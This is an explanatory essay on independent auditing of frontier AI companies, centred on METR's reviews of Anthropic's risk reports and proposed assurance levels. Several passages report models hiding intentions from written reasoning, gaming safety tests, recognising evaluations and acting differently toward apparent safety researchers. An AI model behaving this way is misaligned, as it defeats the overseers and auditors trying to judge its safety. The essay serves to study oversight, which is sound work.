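Anthropic first indicated that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave bad intentions out of that written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

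METR graded the reasoning and evidence behind each claim, then stated whether it agreed. It agreed that the risk was low, but only "mostly" agreed with the claims about hidden reasoning and dangerous goals, because the model might have learned to pursue bad goals without writing about them. The published review lists three significant issues and nine minor ones. An earlier draft listed six significant issues and seventeen minor ones, some of which Anthropic fixed before the final version.

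METR still had to take a good deal on trust. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power from earlier models to Opus 4. It also wanted to test the checklist answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but had interviewed only one by publication, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's. METR considered testing Anthropic's monitoring tools with its own data, but concluded that the data didn't match the behaviour those tools were meant to catch.

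This was an audit under the general definition that Brundage and colleagues use, because a qualified outsider systematically examined public and private evidence to find out whether a company's claims were accurate. It also fits NTIA's definition, which includes audits that only verify claims. But it covered much less than the company-wide audit that Brundage and colleagues advocate, since it measured Anthropic only against the company's own claims. Three of their paper's co-authors work at METR. METR and Anthropic called the work a "review", which is more exact because METR mainly judged whether a written argument held up.

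An auditor can accept a company's conclusion but find fault with its argument. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey, in which the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including METR's own tests of the model.

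The next report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), divided its argument about misalignment (goals or behaviour that developers did not intend) into eight claims. One was that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another was that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of that report and described their October review as "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They thought the report was far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment and were not confident that Anthropic's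 methods would detect a higher risk.

Anthropic had the right to veto that review, although it redacted nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. That right would keep the review out of Bogen's most independent category, whether or not Anthropic used it.

METR had much deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that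 Anthropic had done so.

METR's labels partly match the definitions in the table. In June METR (2026) used "evaluation" for a study in which it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find the upper limit of the model's abilities. It used "review" for judging Anthropic's arguments and "assessment" for investigating what was happening inside the company. Readers cannot tell from the label alone how much METR saw, because the October and November 2026 reviews involved very different access.

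Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. Companies do not make standardised claims about risk that outsiders can clearly confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A model may do well on a safety test simply because its training taught it to game the test.

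This objection is strongest against verification and certification, which need a precise claim or standard. Evaluators and red teams can work without one. METR had to use its own judgement to examine Anthropic's less precise arguments, and other experts might judge differently. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence in its November assessment had several plausible interpretations. Readers cannot see that evidence, so they cannot choose between the interpretations.

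## What was borrowed from financial auditing: independence and levels of assurance

Like METR's readers, investors have long had to rely on someone else's inspection, because they cannot examine a company's contracts or bank records themselves. Modern financial auditing developed in the 19th century, when people began investing in distant ventures such as American railways. Brundage and colleagues draw on financial auditing for much of their proposal, including the idea that an auditor should state how much confidence a conclusion deserves.

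### How the analogy works

A company's managers prepare its financial statements, which report what it owns, owes and earns under published accounting standards. An outside auditor then tests the statements by checking a sample of transactions, since nobody can check them all, for errors large enough to mislead an investor. The auditor also considers the company's internal controls, the routines that prevent or catch mistakes and theft. If two managers must approve every large payment, for example, the auditor might pick 40 such payments and look for both signatures.

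The auditor's opinion gives "reasonable assurance" that the statements are sound, which means a high level of confidence but not a guarantee. In a review, which is cheaper, the accountant mainly asks questions and compares figures. This gives only "limited assurance", meaning that the accountant came across nothing to suggest that the statements were wrong.

AVERI's version replaces the financial statements with the system card, a developer's published report on a model's abilities and risks. It replaces internal controls with the company's safety and security measures and its records of computing power. If a developer reports that copying a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) requires a colleague's approval, an auditor could sample the copies and look for the approvals, as a financial auditor would with payments. The accounting standards are harder to match, because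 AI has no agreed rules for what a system card must contain.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level describes confidence in the auditor's conclusion, not the company's safety, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Length | Access | Taken on trust | What the audit could still miss |
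|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model; a few internal documents | Most of what the company says | Undisclosed systems; gaps between documents and practice |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's inner workings; internal records; staff interviews | That samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
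| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, including their weights; any process or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Tampered monitoring or hardware; collusion |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything above, plus hardware checks and surprise inspections by several teams | Very little | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in cryptography |

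At AAL-1, the auditor can find dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests, and glaring contradictions between a company's policies and its documents. Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first audits at this level. They acknowledge that such work would not qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields.

AAL-2 auditors repeat some of the company's own tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use, so they can catch carelessness and cherry-picked results. Brundage and colleagues equate AAL-2 with reasonable assurance, but this overstates AAL-2. Financial auditors must seek reasonable assurance that accounts contain no large misstatement from error or fraud, while an AAL-2 auditor assumes that the company is not actively lying.

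Auditors start to drop that assumption at AAL-3. One of their tools is compute accounting, which tracks how a company uses its computing power. Suppose its chips could have done 100 units of work in a year, its records explain 90, and training a dangerous model takes five. The company could have used the missing ten units to train such a model, so the auditor would have to find out what happened to them. AAL-4 is meant to satisfy someone who expects the company to cheat at every opportunity, such as a rival government checking compliance with a treaty.

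Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000, and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. An AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit could cost several million dollars a year. They stress that these are loose estimates.

In January 2026 the paper's summary described both AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet feasible. The body was slightly more optimistic, calling AAL-3 at least "very difficult" and AAL-4 "infeasible". It suggested that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year if serious investment began soon. In the meantime, it recommended AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

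### Who pays the auditor

Deep access is of little use if the auditor has a reason to ignore problems. Enron, a Texas energy company, collapsed in 2001 after using off-the-books partnerships to hide its debts. It had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so Andersen was checking arrangements it had helped to design.

At a meeting that February, Andersen's staff discussed the conflicts of interest of Enron's finance chief, who was also earning money from one of the partnerships. They estimated that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year and judged the risks manageable, according to Fox News (2015).

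Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which limited the consulting that auditors could do for the companies they audit. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect and discipline audit firms, but companies still pay their own auditors.

AI auditors find it hard to avoid depending on the companies they audit because there are so few frontier developers. Under the rules in other fields, a client often counts as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an audit firm's annual fees. If an auditor's only clients were the six companies that signed the White House accord, and each paid the same, each would provide almost 17%. An auditor who refuses payment still needs access to the models, and a developer can withhold its next model from an auditor who criticised the last one.

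The best evidence that payment matters comes from a randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants hired private auditors to measure their emissions (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). The regulator certified the auditors and could strike them off, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below the cost of taking the measurements properly, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

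The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two regions and changed the rules for about half of them. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to these plants and paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers repeated a fifth of the readings on unannounced visits. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The least accurate auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit, and the most accurate earned 52,500.

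Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, often placing them just below it. The new rules cut that figure by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not come only from hiring more honest firms. Plants under the new rules also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

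Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements and bonuses together, so they could not measure the effect of each one separately. They also cautioned that the results might not apply to other industries. An engineer can measure the same pollutant from the same chimney again, but two experts may reasonably disagree about whether a developer's safety argument is convincing.

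Gujarat's regulator could also fine a plant or cut off its electricity, which gave owners a reason to act on an honest report. Outside findings about AI often lead to no visible action. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) examined 179 findings of significant risk from outside evaluations and found no specific and proportionate public response from the company in 154 cases (86%). Some companies may have fixed problems without announcing it, so the figure does not show how many problems remain.

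### What readers think an audit means

Financial auditors promise only reasonable assurance, but many people believe an audit guarantees there was no fraud. Accountants call this difference the "expectations gap".

AI audits are easily misunderstood in the same way. In Brundage and colleagues' example of an AAL-1 conclusion, an auditor with three weeks of ordinary access reports that "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". A journalist might shorten this to the headline "Auditors clear model of cyber risk". That would leave out the short time, the limited access, and the possibility that the model can help with familiar attacks or occasionally with new ones.

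A favourable audit opinion does not mean a company is a good investment, since a failing company can report its losses accurately. Similarly, a developer can publish an accurate system card for a dangerous model. Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state its scope, exclusions and assurance level. That would help careful readers, but others may think a company audited at AAL-3 is safer than one audited at AAL-1, when the higher level means only that the audit was more thorough.

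### Where AI differs from a set of accounts

Financial auditors use accounting standards, which set out how a company calculates its profit, and auditing standards, which set out how the auditor checks it. AI evaluators have begun to develop an equivalent of auditing standards. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations, has published AEF-1, which requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and bars payment that depends on the result. But there is still no agreed standard for how much risk is acceptable, or what evidence would show that a safeguard is good enough.

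Financial accounts also describe a period that has ended, whereas a developer can change an AI system the day after the audit. It might give a model access to a new tool or loosen a filter without changing the model itself. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audit conclusions to lapse when the conditions they depend on change. Auditors would review slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, examine major releases and incidents as they happen, and use software to watch for changes in between. Nobody has yet agreed how large a change must be before a conclusion lapses.

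Unlike a financial ledger, an AI model may also behave differently when it is being audited. Evaluators at Anthropic and two outside organisations said that the company's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests (Fortune, October 2025). Anthropic researchers have also examined cases in which a model did not mention a test, but they acknowledged that this was far from enough to establish whether it would behave the same way elsewhere.

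In August 2026, Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, published *User awareness in frontier models*, a study of how models respond to particular people. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude identical tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. They used 280 identities, split equally among well-known AI figures, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. Among other tasks, Claude had to predict how it would act in ethical dilemmas and respond to borderline requests for harmful information.

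When the user appeared to be a well-known AI figure, Claude's stated confidence in its predictions of its own behavior was on average 1.4 percentage points lower than with ordinary users. It refused borderline requests about as often for both groups. Safety researchers made up 23 of the 280 identities but eight of the ten that produced the largest overall shifts. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, Claude's confidence fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious.

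Zhong and colleagues then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Stated confidence was lower for Askell in 22 of them, but the difference was statistically significant in only 16. Most of the newer models rarely mentioned the user's identity in their written reasoning, so an auditor reading it could easily miss the effect. The shifts were mostly small and not obviously harmful, but they were largest for the kind of people who test models.

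Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discussed a related difficulty as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Volkswagen cheated deliberately, but a model could learn to behave differently in tests without its developer intending it. AVERI's levels mainly measure protection against error and deceit by the developer, so an AAL-4 auditor might establish that a developer had hidden nothing and still not know how its model behaves outside tests.

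Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it does not appear to recognise a test. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and worked on the study, replies that sampling ordinary conversations would not reveal new problems before they occur.

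### Remedies and objections

The Gujarat experiment supports having someone other than the audited company pay the auditor. Brundage and colleagues would require this at AAL-3 and above, and suggest that the money could come from insurers, a fund run by a regulator, an industry levy or large customers. They do not choose among these options, because few studies have compared them. Insurers have a financial reason to want accurate audits, but they can price everyday failures more easily than the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

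They also propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that would set standards, accredit auditors, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. It could ask a second auditor to repeat an audit with the same access, much as the engineers in Gujarat repeated pollution readings. The government would approve its standards, and people from outside the AI and auditing industries would hold a significant share of its board seats.

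The PCAOB's record shows the limits of this idea. Its inspectors have repeatedly found auditors who paid too little attention to detail or ticked boxes instead of looking for deeper problems. Standards can also take years to change, while AI systems change within months. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, by Bogen and her co-authors at the Center for Democracy and Technology, warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than the public.

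Accreditation would at least give buyers some evidence that an auditor was competent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the White House accord calls for independent assessments without saying who may conduct them or what independence requires. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts, independent checks on quality and, where appropriate, accreditation. Her article discloses that her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance, so the firm would probably gain business from such rules.

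Her criticism of the accord is still fair. But Gujarat's auditors were already certified when they filed false reports, so accreditation is unlikely to be enough if companies keep choosing and paying their auditors. AVERI's proposal also has supporters with a stake in it. Its paper's co-authors include employees of an AI insurance company and of UL Solutions, which tests and certifies products.

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies to confirm that the companies were slowing the development of more capable models. At Anthropic, the evaluators would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and could publish their findings. The company could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

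Critics told Krywko that evaluators who worked alongside employees would come to share their outlook. Chiodo imagined them joining staff for Friday drinks and then finding it hard to criticise people who were almost friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called the plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Both also distrusted the power to redact. That concern has some force, given how much Anthropic later redacted from METR's October study.

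Keeping auditors at a distance from the companies they audit also has drawbacks. Chiodo himself says that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents can be as useless as none. Brundage and colleagues would require a waiting period before anyone moved between an auditor and a company it audits, to limit familiarity. They would relax the rule for some specialists because few people have the necessary skills.

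### Product testing and aviation

AI auditing could also borrow from product testing, in which a laboratory examines the product itself. Underwriters Laboratories, for example, tests goods against safety standards, and its mark appears on 22 billion products a year. In the European Union, manufacturers can declare many products safe themselves if they keep the technical evidence and accept legal responsibility, but an accredited outside body must check high-risk ones. Regulators also test products already on sale and can order recalls. This approach suits hazards that a laboratory can measure, such as an electrical fault, better than the open-ended risks of a general-purpose AI model.

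Financial auditors usually report after the event, but aviation regulators must approve an aircraft's design before it can carry passengers, and they can keep an unsafe aircraft on the ground. AI regulators could likewise block the release of an unsafe model, although they would first need to agree on what a safe model is.

Even when a regulator can refuse approval, it matters who does the checking. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees certify much of the company's own work, and Brundage and colleagues report that Boeing self-certified 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

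The Boeing employees who did the certifying were supposed to represent the FAA, but in an internal survey 39% of them said they felt undue pressure from management, and 29% said they feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. In 2020 Congress limited this kind of self-certification and strengthened protection for whistleblowers. Amodei's evaluators would be outsiders, which should make them harder to pressure. They would still need an employer that did not depend on the AI company, and a reporting channel that the company's managers could not block.
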